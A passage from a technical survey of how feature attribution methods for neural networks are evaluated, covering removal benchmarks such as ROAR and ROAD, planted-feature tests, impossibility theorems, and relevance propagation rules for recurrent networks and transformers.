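Deletion and insertion can disagree for good reasons. In the earlier model min(1, x₁ + x₂), either input is enough to produce the maximum output. If we add a third input that does nothing, the ranking x₁, x₂, x₃ has a deletion area of 0.5, while x₁, x₃, x₂ has a worse area of 0.83 because it puts the useless input second. Insertion gives both rankings 0.83, because the output reaches its maximum as soon as x₁ is added. A method therefore has to find all the evidence to do well on deletion, but only enough to restore the output to do well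 on insertion.

### Lost evidence or a strange picture

Painting most of a photograph's pixels grey may lower a network's output because it removes evidence, or because the altered picture is off-distribution for a network trained only on whole photographs. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, and it labelled 76.7% of the test pictures correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.5%. The remaining 10% of the pixels still held most of the evidence, but the original network could not use it.

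Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the objection needs a stronger argument. They point out that, for one trained model, the output undoubtedly changed because someone replaced parts of the input. A model familiar with such inputs would have been a different model, trained on different data.

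Their own objection is that a model's response to unfamiliar inputs depends on factors an explanation shouldn't reflect, such as the random initial weights and the training settings. They imagine training BERT to judge the sentiment of single words and then explaining its output by replacing each word with a mask token. The score is the output for the word minus the output for the mask. Because the mask never appeared in training, its output depends largely on the initial weights, whereas readers expect the explanation to reflect what the model learned from data.

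To make altered inputs familiar to the model, Hase and colleagues add a copy of every example in a training batch, with the same label but 50 to 95% of its words removed at random. Across six text datasets, this lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points but raised it on altered inputs by up to 22.9 points. It also changed the results of removal tests on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages. A random search for the words whose removal most reduced the model's confidence found an average reduction of 55.8 points for ordinary models and 31.6 for models trained on altered copies.

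Part of that difference must come from how the ordinary models respond to strange inputs. But the extra training also teaches a model to work with fewer words, so it may rely on different evidence afterwards. Someone who has to explain a model already in use would have to replace it to apply this remedy.

The choice of substitute matters too. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words and found that ordinary models stayed most accurate when the words were replaced with a mask token or the network's attention to their positions was blocked. Averaging the prediction over plausible replacement words often gave accuracy more than ten points lower.

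### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues propose a test called ROAR (remove and retrain). The tester uses an attribution method to score the pixels in every training and test picture, then replaces the highest-scored 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels in each picture with the average colour. The tester then trains a new network from random weights on the altered training pictures and measures its accuracy on the altered test pictures. A large drop in accuracy counts in the method's favour. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 variants of attribution methods on three datasets (ImageNet, food photographs and bird photographs), training five networks for each altered dataset.

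They also included two controls that ignore the model: a random ranking and a Sobel filter (a simple edge detector). Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than the random ranking on every dataset and at every level of removal. These three methods also did no better than the edge detector. SmoothGrad did worse than the random ranking too.

Two variants did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores from each noisy copy before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance across the copies. Squaring without averaging lifted the three basic methods only slightly above random. Hooker and colleagues could not explain why the combination worked so well, but they noticed that both variants tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed more scattered pixels.

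If accuracy does not fall, a ROAR result is ambiguous because the removed pixels may have been useless or the remaining ones may contain the same information. Hooker and colleagues recommend testing many levels of removal, since accuracy should drop sharply once every copy of the information is removed.

A less obvious problem appears in the artificial data they used to validate the test. Each example has 16 inputs:

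$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\,\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol\varepsilon}{10}, \qquad y = 1 \text{ if } z > 0$$

Here z determines the label, η is noise shared by all the inputs, and ε is separate noise for each. Only the first four entries of **a** are nonzero, so only four inputs are informative about the label. Hooker and colleagues fitted a least-squares model and removed the 12 uninformative inputs first, which they considered the worst possible order. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it stayed level until 75% of the inputs were gone and they began removing the informative ones. They concluded that only the test with retraining had correctly exposed a bad ranking.

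However, the original model does use those 12 inputs. They contain the shared noise η, so the model can subtract it from the four informative inputs. The best weights are proportional to

$$\mathbf{a} - \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{|\mathbf{d}|^2 + 0.01}\,\mathbf{d}$$

and they are generally non-zero even where **a** is zero. Removing the 12 inputs therefore does real damage to this model. A retrained model recovers because the four informative inputs are enough to cancel the noise among themselves. ROAR thus measures where the data contain information about the label, which can differ from what a particular model relies on. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one that produced the scores, but they argue that when accuracy falls, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original network as well.

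### What the shape of the hole gives away

Retraining also lets the new network learn from which pixels were removed. Suppose pictures are labeled by whether an object is on the left or the right. A good method gives high scores to the object, so the tester blanks out the left side of one class and the right side of the other. The retrained network can then infer the label from the position of the blank, so its accuracy stays high and the method fails ROAR even though it found the right pixels.

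This example comes from Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. They express the problem in terms of mutual information I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the mask that records which pixels are missing, and x′ the altered picture. Then

$$I(x'; C) = I(x'; C \mid M) + I(M; C) - I(M; C \mid x')$$

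The left side limits how accurate the retrained network can be. The tester wants to measure I(x′; C | M), the information in the remaining pixel values. I(M; C) is the information in the mask, and the last term cancels it only to the extent that the mask is hard to recover from the altered picture. If every missing pixel has the same fixed colour, the mask is easy to recover, so the last term is close to zero and cancels almost none of I(M; C).

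Rong and colleagues found that the leak was large. They trained a network on masks from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, without any pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the complete pictures. A random mask cannot leak the class, so ROAR's comparison with random rankings was probably biased against any method that marks the shape of the object.

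Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the holes hard to see. It fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, giving the four direct ones a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each, and adds a little noise. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves for all of them together. The filled pictures are closer to normal photographs, so the tester can skip retraining. Rong and colleagues found that rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least relevant were removed first. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD and more than an hour with ROAR.

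The new filling also made the rankings from the two removal orders agree more. Their correlation was −0.01 with a fixed colour and retraining, and 0.61 with the neighbour average.

It also changed which methods ranked best. Among versions of integrated gradients, ordinary SmoothGrad averaging came first in both orders, and the squared and variance versions came last. Hooker and colleagues had found nearly the reverse. Rong and colleagues used smaller images and a smaller network, so their result does not refute the earlier one, but a user who chose a method based on ROAR alone could have chosen badly.

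ROAD leaves in place another distortion, which comes from the shape of the removed region. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared randomly blanking out scattered pixels with randomly blanking out a single rectangle in photographs of birds. With half of each picture removed, retrained networks reached 71% accuracy with scattered pixels and 28% with the rectangle. With 90% removed, the figures were 62% and 5%. Scattered pixels are easy to guess from their neighbours, whereas a rectangle may hide the whole bird. Neither kind of removal uses any information about the model, so whether an attribution method scores "better than random" depends on the shape of the random mask.

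A method can therefore score better by producing compact blobs. Song and colleagues took existing heatmaps and applied either a blur or a filter that spreads the highest scores to neighbouring pixels. These operations use no information from the model, yet they improved the ROAR result in 150 of 162 comparisons and the ROAD result in 154 of 162. Without this processing, the smoothness of the masks accounted for 82 to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods. This may partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which removed whole objects, did well.

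Song and colleagues correctly stress that processing a heatmap without access to the model cannot add information about the model, but this does not necessarily make the blurred map worse. Averaging noisy measurements also discards information, and it often gives a better estimate. The comparison of scattered pixels with rectangles is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because a random rectangle is not an estimate of anything.

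### Planting the evidence

A tester can also plant evidence instead of removing it, and train a network that has to use it. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) construct such tests by modifying datasets.

In a simple planted-evidence test, the tester assigns bird photographs to class A or class B by tossing a coin, then stamps a small watermark in the corner of every picture in class A. Nothing else in the photographs predicts the class, so a network that labels 95% of new pictures correctly must be using the watermark. Without it, no network could do better than 50% on average. To check an attribution method, the tester divides the sum of its absolute scores inside the watermark by the sum for the whole picture. If the watermark covers 4% of the picture, random scores would put about 4% of the total there, and a faithful method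 should put far more.

Zhou and colleagues used modified datasets to evaluate saliency maps, attention weights and rationales (extracts that a text model selects as grounds for its answer). They found several deficiencies and recommend testing new methods against a known correct answer before deployment. The gradient did well on Yona and Greenfeld's paired photographs, which also had a known answer, but a method that succeeds with one kind of planted evidence may fail with another.

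Even when researchers plant a feature, the correct scores can be unclear. Class B is marked by having no watermark, so the network may rely on an ordinary patch of sky in the corner. A method with a sky-coloured baseline would give that patch a score of zero. If the planted signal is a slight blur over the whole picture, no region is the right one to highlight. The network may also use other pixels to make the signal easier to detect, just as the least-squares model used uninformative inputs to cancel noise. High scores outside the watermark are therefore not always mistakes. Researchers also plant shortcuts in text, for example by tying a rare word to a label.

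Unlike the tester in all these tests, a user who inspects heatmaps for problems usually does not know what to look for. Adebayo and different co-authors studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They added spurious signals to image datasets, trained networks that demonstrably relied on them, and examined whether explanations would reveal this reliance to someone who did not suspect it. The explanations were ineffective, especially for signals with no visible outline, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods also appeared to show reliance on a spurious signal in networks that did not use it.

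This sets a higher standard than the watermark test. Users can detect an unknown problem only if a faulty network's heatmap looks different from a sound one's and they recognise what the difference means. In Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup example, the word "Posting" was obviously irrelevant once users saw its high score. High scores on the background of an X-ray are much harder to interpret.

### Rankings that change with the setting

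Most of the studies above used only a few networks and datasets. Duan and colleagues built a benchmark, Meta-Rank, to find out how far the results carry over to others. They tested eight attribution methods on six image networks and four datasets, though not in every combination, for a total of 26 settings counting both removal orders. In each setting they ranked the methods by the area under the deletion curve, then compared rankings from settings that differed in one respect. They called a rank correlation above 0.8 strong.

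| What differed between the settings | Comparisons | Strong correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 18 | 2 |
| Dataset | 18 | 5 |
| Removal order | 9 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation ranked among the best methods for the image network VGG-19 on ImageNet but third from last for the same type of network on food photographs. Relevance propagation came last on ImageNet with one network and did much better with two others.

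The threshold is strict for a list of eight. If one method drops four places and the rest keep their order, the correlation falls to 0.76. A weak result in the table may therefore mean that a few methods moved but the overall order is still recognisable. But someone choosing a method usually wants one from the top of the list, and a single method moving four places can change which methods are there.

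Duan and colleagues also repeated the test in four settings with ROAD's filling method and again found no strong correlations. This does not contradict Rong and colleagues, whose improved figure of 0.61 would count as moderate on the same scale. Rankings did, however, stay stable across training stages of the same network. A developer who tests methods halfway through training can therefore probably keep the best one, but has much less reason to trust the winner of a published benchmark on another network.

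Duan and colleagues combined the 26 rankings by computing how often each method beat each other method and turning these frequencies into one score per method. Gradient times input came first, integrated gradients second and Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT third. All three measure contributions against a reference value, which may help them in a test that replaces pixels with such a value. Duan and colleagues hope that varying the settings will neutralise the bias caused by removal, but averaging cannot cancel a bias that all the settings share.

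### A limit that holds for any kind of input

Better benchmarks cannot remove every doubt, because the scores do not determine the answers to some questions. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* for methods that are both complete (the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′)) and linear (if one model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs). Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties. For a model that adds up separate functions, one per feature, they give each feature the score that its own function would get alone.

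The theorem also assumes that the model could be any function in a moderately rich class, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy. Under these assumptions, a user who draws a conclusion about the model's behavior from the scores can do no better in the worst case than guessing at random.

One feature is enough to see why. Suppose its value is 1 and its baseline is 0. Completeness then forces the score to be f(1) − f(0), whatever happens in between or beyond. Consider three models:

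| Model | f(0) | f(1) | Score | f(1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily: f(x) = x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Rises to 1 at x = 0.5, then stays level | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Rises to 1.5 at x = 0.75, then falls at a rate of 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

A user wants to know whether raising the feature from 1 to 1.1 will raise the output. It will in the first model and will not in the other two, yet the score is 1 every time. Suppose the user answers "yes" with probability q after seeing that score. The answer is right with probability q for the first model and 1 − q for the third. In general, if sensitivity is the lowest chance of a correct "yes" and specificity the lowest chance of a correct "no", then

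$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

Tossing a weighted coin that ignores the scores gives a sum of exactly 1. With more features, one can add such functions together, each with its own shape, so a given list of scores may be consistent with almost any pattern of behaviour near the input.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to three common uses of attribution: describing how a model behaves near an input, finding spurious features, and telling someone what to change to get a different decision. For example, a loan applicant whose income has a large positive attribution score cannot conclude that a slightly higher income would help.

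This is a worst-case result, and a particular trained network may be smooth enough between the baseline and the input for the guess to work. But the user would need evidence of that smoothness, which completeness and linearity do not provide.

The theorem does not cover gradients, because they are not complete. In the table, gradients distinguish the three models, with slopes of 1, 0 and −2. They are suitable only for very small changes, because the model's slope can change just beyond the point where the gradient was taken. Complete methods also remain useful for measuring how much the output differs between the input and the baseline, because their scores are guaranteed to add up to that difference.

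For many other questions, it is simplest to run the model again. A user can compute f(1.1) to find out what happens at 1.1, or sample points to check a whole neighbourhood. If the model behaves unexpectedly in 10% of the neighbourhood, the chance that 30 random samples all miss that region is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that once the user has defined the task precisely, repeated evaluation can outperform more complex attribution methods.

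Hase and colleagues' experiments on text support this. The task was to find a small set of words that kept the model confident in its prediction. With the same limit on model runs for each method, trying random sets and keeping the best one beat LIME in nine of ten comparisons. A search that improved its sets step by step did better still. Both searches optimised the quantity that the test measured, so they might not win at a different task.

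Ranking features is also difficult when they duplicate one another. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that ranking two collinear features (features that rise and fall together in a straight line) amounts to a coin flip. They propose averaging Shapley values over an ensemble of models. Neighbouring pixels are close to collinear, since Rong and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.89 between direct neighbours in CIFAR-10. Which of two adjacent pixels ranks higher hardly matters for a heatmap, but the ranking of two sensors on different machines could matter a great deal.

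Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem applies to any list of features, not just images, including sensor readings or the numbers that represent a word. The proof assumes continuous values, though they note that the same conclusion holds for discrete inputs with enough possible values. A part that can only be present or absent is a special case. If it is the only part, no values lie between the baseline and the input, and its score is exactly the effect of removing it. With 12 such parts, there are 4,096 combinations, each with its own output, and 12 scores cannot determine all the outputs.

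## Propagating relevance through new architectures

Moving an attribution method from images to text or sensor data usually means changing the network as well as the data. Convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the picture, often process photographs, while recurrent networks or transformers process sequences. If the method's scores get worse, either change could be the cause. Researchers can help separate the two by testing the method on transformers that classify photographs, which changes the network but keeps the pictures the same.

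### The same photographs on eight networks

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, tested 13 attribution methods on eight image classifiers. They used the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs for every network and always attributed the score of the predicted class. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network. ViT-B/16 is a standard vision transformer, which treats an image as a sequence of patches. Its attention layers update each patch with a weighted average of information from all the patches. The other six networks change this design, for example by restricting attention to local windows. Two of them, both versions of EfficientViT, use linear attention, which needs less computation and omits the softmax (the function that turns raw attention scores into weights adding up to 1).

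The main test was the pointing game, which counts how often the highest-scored pixel falls inside a box around the object. The boxes were so large that a random pixel landed inside about 60% of the time. A stricter measure is the share of the total score that lies within the object's exact outline. A random map averages 0.18 on this measure.

| Method | Box, ResNet-50 | Box, ViT-B/16 | Box, EfficientViT-B2 | Outline, ResNet-50 | Outline, ViT-B/16 | Outline, EfficientViT-B2 |
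|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| VarGrad | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| GradCAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| GradCAM++ | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.30 |

A method's rank on one network only weakly predicted its rank on another. The correlation between two networks' box rankings averaged 0.35, and it was 0.17 for ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2. GradCAM, one of the best methods on ResNet-50, did worse than a random pixel on EfficientViT-B2. GradCAM++, a variant that divides by a sum of second and third derivatives, failed on ViT-B/16 too. Nishankar and colleagues argue that when attention links all the patches, the terms in that sum can cancel, and dividing by a number near zero magnifies noise.

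The box test also overstated how well GradCAM performed. GradCAM scored 1.00 on three of the transformers, but only 51 to 60% of its total attribution lay within the object's outline. On several of these networks, it computes a grid of 7 by 7 cells and enlarges it 32 times. A compact blob near the middle of a photograph will usually have its peak inside a large central box. VarGrad equalled or beat GradCAM on five of the eight networks when measured by the outline.

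How well the rankings seem to transfer also depends on the measure. The five methods in the table and gradient times input have both scores. When these six are ranked by their published averages, the ranks on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 correlate at 0.56 by the box and 0.82 by the outline. The outline ranks on ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 correlate at −0.09. Six methods is a very small sample, but these figures suggest that linear attention changes the ranking more than ordinary attention does.

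Both measures are based on where the scores fall, so they assess something closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. The benchmark's most direct test of faithfulness correlated the scores with changes in the output, but its averages were too close to zero to distinguish the methods (p = 0.57). The networks also range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so some of the differences may come from size.

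Relevance propagation needs a rule for each kind of operation in a network, whereas gradients can be computed for any differentiable network. AttnLRP, a form of relevance propagation for transformers, came fourth of the 13 methods on ViT-B/16 by the box test, but it has no published rules for the attention in the other transformers.

### Three rules for dividing relevance

Let a_i be the activation of unit i and w_ij the weight from unit i to unit j in the layer above. Unit i then contributes z_ij = a_i w_ij to unit j. The epsilon rule divides the relevance of unit j in proportion to these contributions:

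$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj} + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\sum_k z_{kj}\big)}\,R_j$$

In the epsilon rule, the small constant ε prevents division by zero and absorbs a little relevance. The gamma rule strengthens the positive weights by replacing w_ij with w_ij + γ max(0, w_ij). The positive-weights rule leaves out negative contributions, and the gamma rule approaches it as γ grows. All three rules pass relevance through a ReLU unchanged.

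Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\,2x_1 - 2x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0,\,x_1 + x_2), \quad f = 3h_1 - h_2, \quad g = 3h_2 - h_1$$

At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the hidden units are h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 3, so f = 3 and g = 7. Under the epsilon rule with ε = 0, each hidden unit's relevance for f is its contribution to f, which is 6 for h₁ and −3 for h₂. These add up to 3. The input x₁ contributed 4 to h₁ and x₂ contributed −2, for a total of 2, so x₁ receives 4/2 × 6 = 12 and x₂ receives −2/2 × 6 = −6. The inputs contributed 2 and 1 to h₂, so its relevance of −3 splits into −2 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. The final scores are 10 for x₁ and −7 for x₂, which also add up to 3.

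| Rule | Hidden units, for f | x₁ and x₂, for f | Sum | x₁ and x₂, for g | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon, ε = 0 | 6, −3 | 10, −7 | 3 | 2, 5 | 7 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 4, −1 | 4.67, −1.67 | 3 | 4.08, 2.92 | 7 |
| Positive weights | 3, 0 | 3, 0 | 3 | 4.67, 2.33 | 7 |

Every row conserves relevance. With ε = 0.1 instead, the scores for f would be 9.19 and −6.47, and their sum would fall to 2.72 because ε absorbs the rest.

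The rules still rank the inputs to g differently, and conservation cannot settle such differences. The epsilon rule gives x₂ the larger score, while the other two give x₁ the larger score. Setting x₁ to zero lowers g by 4 and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 5, so leave-one-out produces the same ranking as the epsilon rule.

Wang and colleagues note that the epsilon rule is equivalent to gradient times input, up to a scaling factor, when ε is negligible. It therefore inherits the noise of gradients in deep networks, which is the main reason to use the other two rules.

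### Maps that barely depend on the later layers

In the example, the positive-weights rule would give x₁ most of the relevance whatever the output layer was. The unit h₁ passes all its relevance to x₁, and h₂ passes two thirds. The output layer only determines how relevance is split between h₁ and h₂, so x₁ always receives between 67% and 100% of the total.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, proved that this range shrinks as layers accumulate. Under the positive-weights rule, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which has the form C = **cγ**ᵀ. For any relevance vector **v** that arrives from the later layers,

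$$C\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{c}\,(\boldsymbol\gamma^{\top}\mathbf{v})$$

The bracket is a single number. The later layers, which distinguish one class from another, can therefore change the heatmap's brightness or flip its sign, but its pattern is always **c**.

To measure this in real networks, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance at a late layer with two unrelated random vectors and propagated each back to the input. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the two results had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 for most of the modified backward rules they tried. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical. Few people noticed this similarity between classes, possibly because most test photographs contain only one object.

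DeepLIFT and the epsilon rule without its stabiliser did not converge. But DeepLIFT did converge when the researchers stopped positive and negative relevance from affecting each other. A popular hybrid uses the epsilon rule in the last layers and a mostly positive rule in the earlier layers. With this hybrid on VGG-16, the later layers could change which regions of the map were bright, but not the finer detail.

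The study also corrects an earlier result on guided backpropagation. Sixt and colleagues confirmed that a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code had kept the method's maps identical when the early layers were randomised. After the correction, the method still failed the randomisation test because its map barely changed when only the later layers were randomised.

The theorem matters for sequences because a recurrent network applies the same layer at every time step. Unrolled over 200 readings, the network becomes a chain of at least 200 layers, so the positive-weights rule should converge there too. Sixt and colleagues point this out but do not measure it.

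Their theorem does not cover guided backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero on the way back instead of ignoring negative weights. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, offer one explanation for both kinds of method. A ReLU unit is active only if its weights point roughly in the same direction as the input. A backward rule that removes the negative terms leaves a sum of such weight vectors, whose components in other directions tend to cancel. They prove that, for a network with one wide hidden layer of random weights, the attribution map approaches the input image itself.

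This explains why such maps look convincing and why they survive randomisation. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the maps show which input information the model used, rather than scoring the inputs. But the theorem does little to support that conclusion for a trained network, because a copy of the picture appears even when the network has learned nothing.

The backward calculation may retain some of the information missing from the heatmap. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) treats relevance as a distribution over paths through the network and measures the distance between two such distributions. This distance separated trained from randomised networks even when their heatmaps looked alike. A developer could use it to compare networks, but it does not help someone who sees only the heatmap.

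### Gates in recurrent networks

The LSTM, a common recurrent network, controls its memory with gates. A gate is a number between 0 and 1, computed from the input, that multiplies a signal. The rules above cover weighted sums, so they do not determine how to divide the relevance of a product between the gate and the signal.

Suppose a gate of 0.5 multiplies a signal of 4 to give 2. Gradient times input assigns 0.5 × 4 = 2 to the gate and 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the signal, so the attributions sum to 4, twice the output. Such errors could compound over many time steps. Arras and colleagues proposed giving all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate, which treats the gate as a constant weight. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) reports that this rule has a theoretical justification for LSTMs and outperformed gradient times input in experiments.

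The rule gives a score of zero to any word that acts only through a gate, even if the word changes the output. For example, if "very" in "very good" only opens a gate from 0.5 to 1, it doubles the signal from "good" but still scores zero. Someone who wants to know which words supplied the evidence may accept this, but the score would mislead someone deciding which words could be deleted.

### Attention and layer normalisation

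Attention contains products as well. From each token, which can also be an image patch, a transformer computes a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another's key gives a raw score, or logit. The softmax turns the logits into weights, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. In a simplified form that leaves out the value projection, the output for token j is

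$$y_j = \sum_i p_{ij}\,x_i$$

The weights p_ij depend on the tokens too, much as a gate does. For centred inputs, Ali and colleagues proved that gradient times input changes the total relevance by

$$2\sum_j \operatorname{Cov}_j(q,\,x)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}$$

where the covariance is between the logits q and the token vectors x. It is seldom zero, because the logits are functions of the tokens. Some attention heads (parallel copies of the attention operation) can therefore get too much relevance and others too little.

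Layer normalisation causes a larger loss. It subtracts the mean of a set of activations and divides by their standard deviation, with a small constant ε for stability. Ali and colleagues proved that

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + \operatorname{Var}[x]}\,\sum_i R(y_i)$$

With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, only about a hundred-thousandth of the relevance passes through. This is because doubling all the inputs hardly changes the normalised output, so the gradient in that direction is almost zero.

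Their repair, which later papers call CP-LRP, treats the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants during the backward pass. Each layer then becomes linear, and the epsilon rule applies. A programmer only has to block the gradient at those two places and compute gradient times input as usual.

To test the repair, Ali and colleagues started from blank tokens, plotted insertion curves for the correct class's probability, and measured the area under them. They also tested each half of the repair separately. IMDB and SST-2 contain film reviews, and BACE contains molecules.

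| Method | IMDB | SST-2 | BACE | Emotions in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.673 | 0.664 | 0.624 | 0.516 |
| Gradient times input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.646 | 0.652 |
| Constant attention weights only | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.645 | 0.675 |
| Constant standard deviation only | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.702 | 0.735 |
| Both (CP-LRP) | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.707 | 0.750 |

The full repair ranked first on all nine datasets, which also included dialogue and images of digits. Since it helped with such different data, the fault was probably in the network's layers. Nearly all the improvement came from the repair to layer normalisation, and treating only the attention weights as constant made the results slightly worse on two of the datasets shown.

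The two proofs show where gradient times input loses or adds relevance. They also show that holding the weights constant restores conservation, but not that it is the right remedy. As with the LSTM rule, a token that affects the output only by shifting attention to other tokens receives no relevance.

### Sending relevance through the softmax

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, wanted to give credit for the attention weights too. They approximate the softmax by a straight line at the current logits. If logit x_i produces weight s_i, and the weights have relevances R_j, the logit receives

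$$R(x_i) = x_i\Big(R_i - s_i\sum_j R_j\Big)$$

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) uses the chain rule to show that gradient times input gives this result for a softmax. Suppose the logits are 2 and 0, so the softmax weights are about 0.88 and 0.12, and those weights have relevances of 1 and 0. The first logit gets 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 and the second gets 0. Achtibat and colleagues assign the remaining 0.76 to a hidden bias. They argue that a softmax should have one because each output is still 1/N when all N logits are zero.

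The scores are still partly arbitrary after this derivation. Adding 1 to both logits does not affect the attention weights, but it changes the scores to 0.36 and −0.12.

For products, AttnLRP gives half the relevance to each factor. This split is also principled, because it equals the Shapley value of a two-factor product when the baseline is zero. The factor added second gets all the credit, and each factor is second in half of the orders. In attention, relevance is split equally between the attention weights and the values. The weights' share then passes through the softmax to the logits, where it is split equally between the queries and keys. Achtibat and colleagues report more faithful scores than competing methods on vision transformers and several language models, including LLaMa 2, using about as much compute as one backward pass.

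When products follow one another, the equal split depends on the order of multiplication, even though that order doesn't change the answer. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng et al., 2025) uses the example 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the program multiplies 2 by 3 first, the factors get 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives each factor 24 in both cases, and Shapley values computed over all three factors together would be 8 each.

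You and colleagues found the same effect in a small trained network with linear attention, where the order of multiplication also doesn't affect the output. The AttnLRP scores from the two orders correlated at only 0.79, while integrated gradients gave identical scores. The researchers then compared both repairs on BERT. The removal gap in the table is the model's average output when the lowest-scored words are removed first, minus its average output when the highest-scored words are removed first. A larger gap indicates a better ranking.

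| Method | SST, correlation with leave-one-out | SST, removal gap | IMDB, correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB, removal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

AttnLRP did better than CP-LRP on the removal gap for SST, but worse for IMDB. CP-LRP agreed more closely with leave-one-out on SST, and the two were nearly level on IMDB. Leave-one-out is a doubtful standard here because both methods beat it on the removal gap and it misses redundant evidence. The comparison therefore doesn't show which method is better. It does help locate where they disagree, since switching from AttnLRP's treatment of attention to CP-LRP's on SST improved the match with leave-one-out most in the middle and later layers.

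New kinds of layer keep appearing, and each would need its own propagation rule. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) proposes writing rules for elementary operations, such as multiplication, so that any layer built from them automatically has a rule. This would fill gaps like those in the vision benchmark. However, rules for single operations can give different scores to two programs that compute the same function, as the example of 2 × 3 × 4 shows.

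### Position, and settings chosen by their results

Attention doesn't account for word order, so transformers supply each token's position separately. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier rules for transformers gave positions no relevance. In some models, the first layer receives the sum of a word vector and a position vector. If an entry is 3 in the word vector and 1 in the position vector, and their sum has a relevance of 8, the epsilon rule gives 6 to the word and 2 to the position, so counting only the word loses the 2. Ali and colleagues had avoided this loss when they checked conservation by treating the sum as the input.

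Bakish and colleagues add rules for several ways of encoding position and report better results than AttnLRP on both text and images. They prove that their rules conserve relevance. But when they combine the word and position scores into one score per token, they follow earlier practice and keep only the positive parts, so the final scores need not add up to the output.

Researchers chose other settings based on how the resulting maps looked. Achtibat and colleagues use the gamma rule only in vision transformers, because they saw noise in those maps but not in the scores for language models. *Playing the Network Backward* selects a configuration for localisation, then reports the best localisation of any method it tested on ViT-B/16. With that configuration, sending relevance only through the values scored 0.711, while using the full gradient through the attention block scored 0.624. Such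 choices may suit photographs, but people can't check a map of a sensor recording by looking for an object.

The rules themselves can run on any data that a suitable transformer accepts. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies AttnLRP's approach to a transformer that forecasts time series, with the forecast as the target. It averages the absolute scores over many samples and uses the result in place of the average squared gradient. For a linear forecast with weights w_j, the two quantities are

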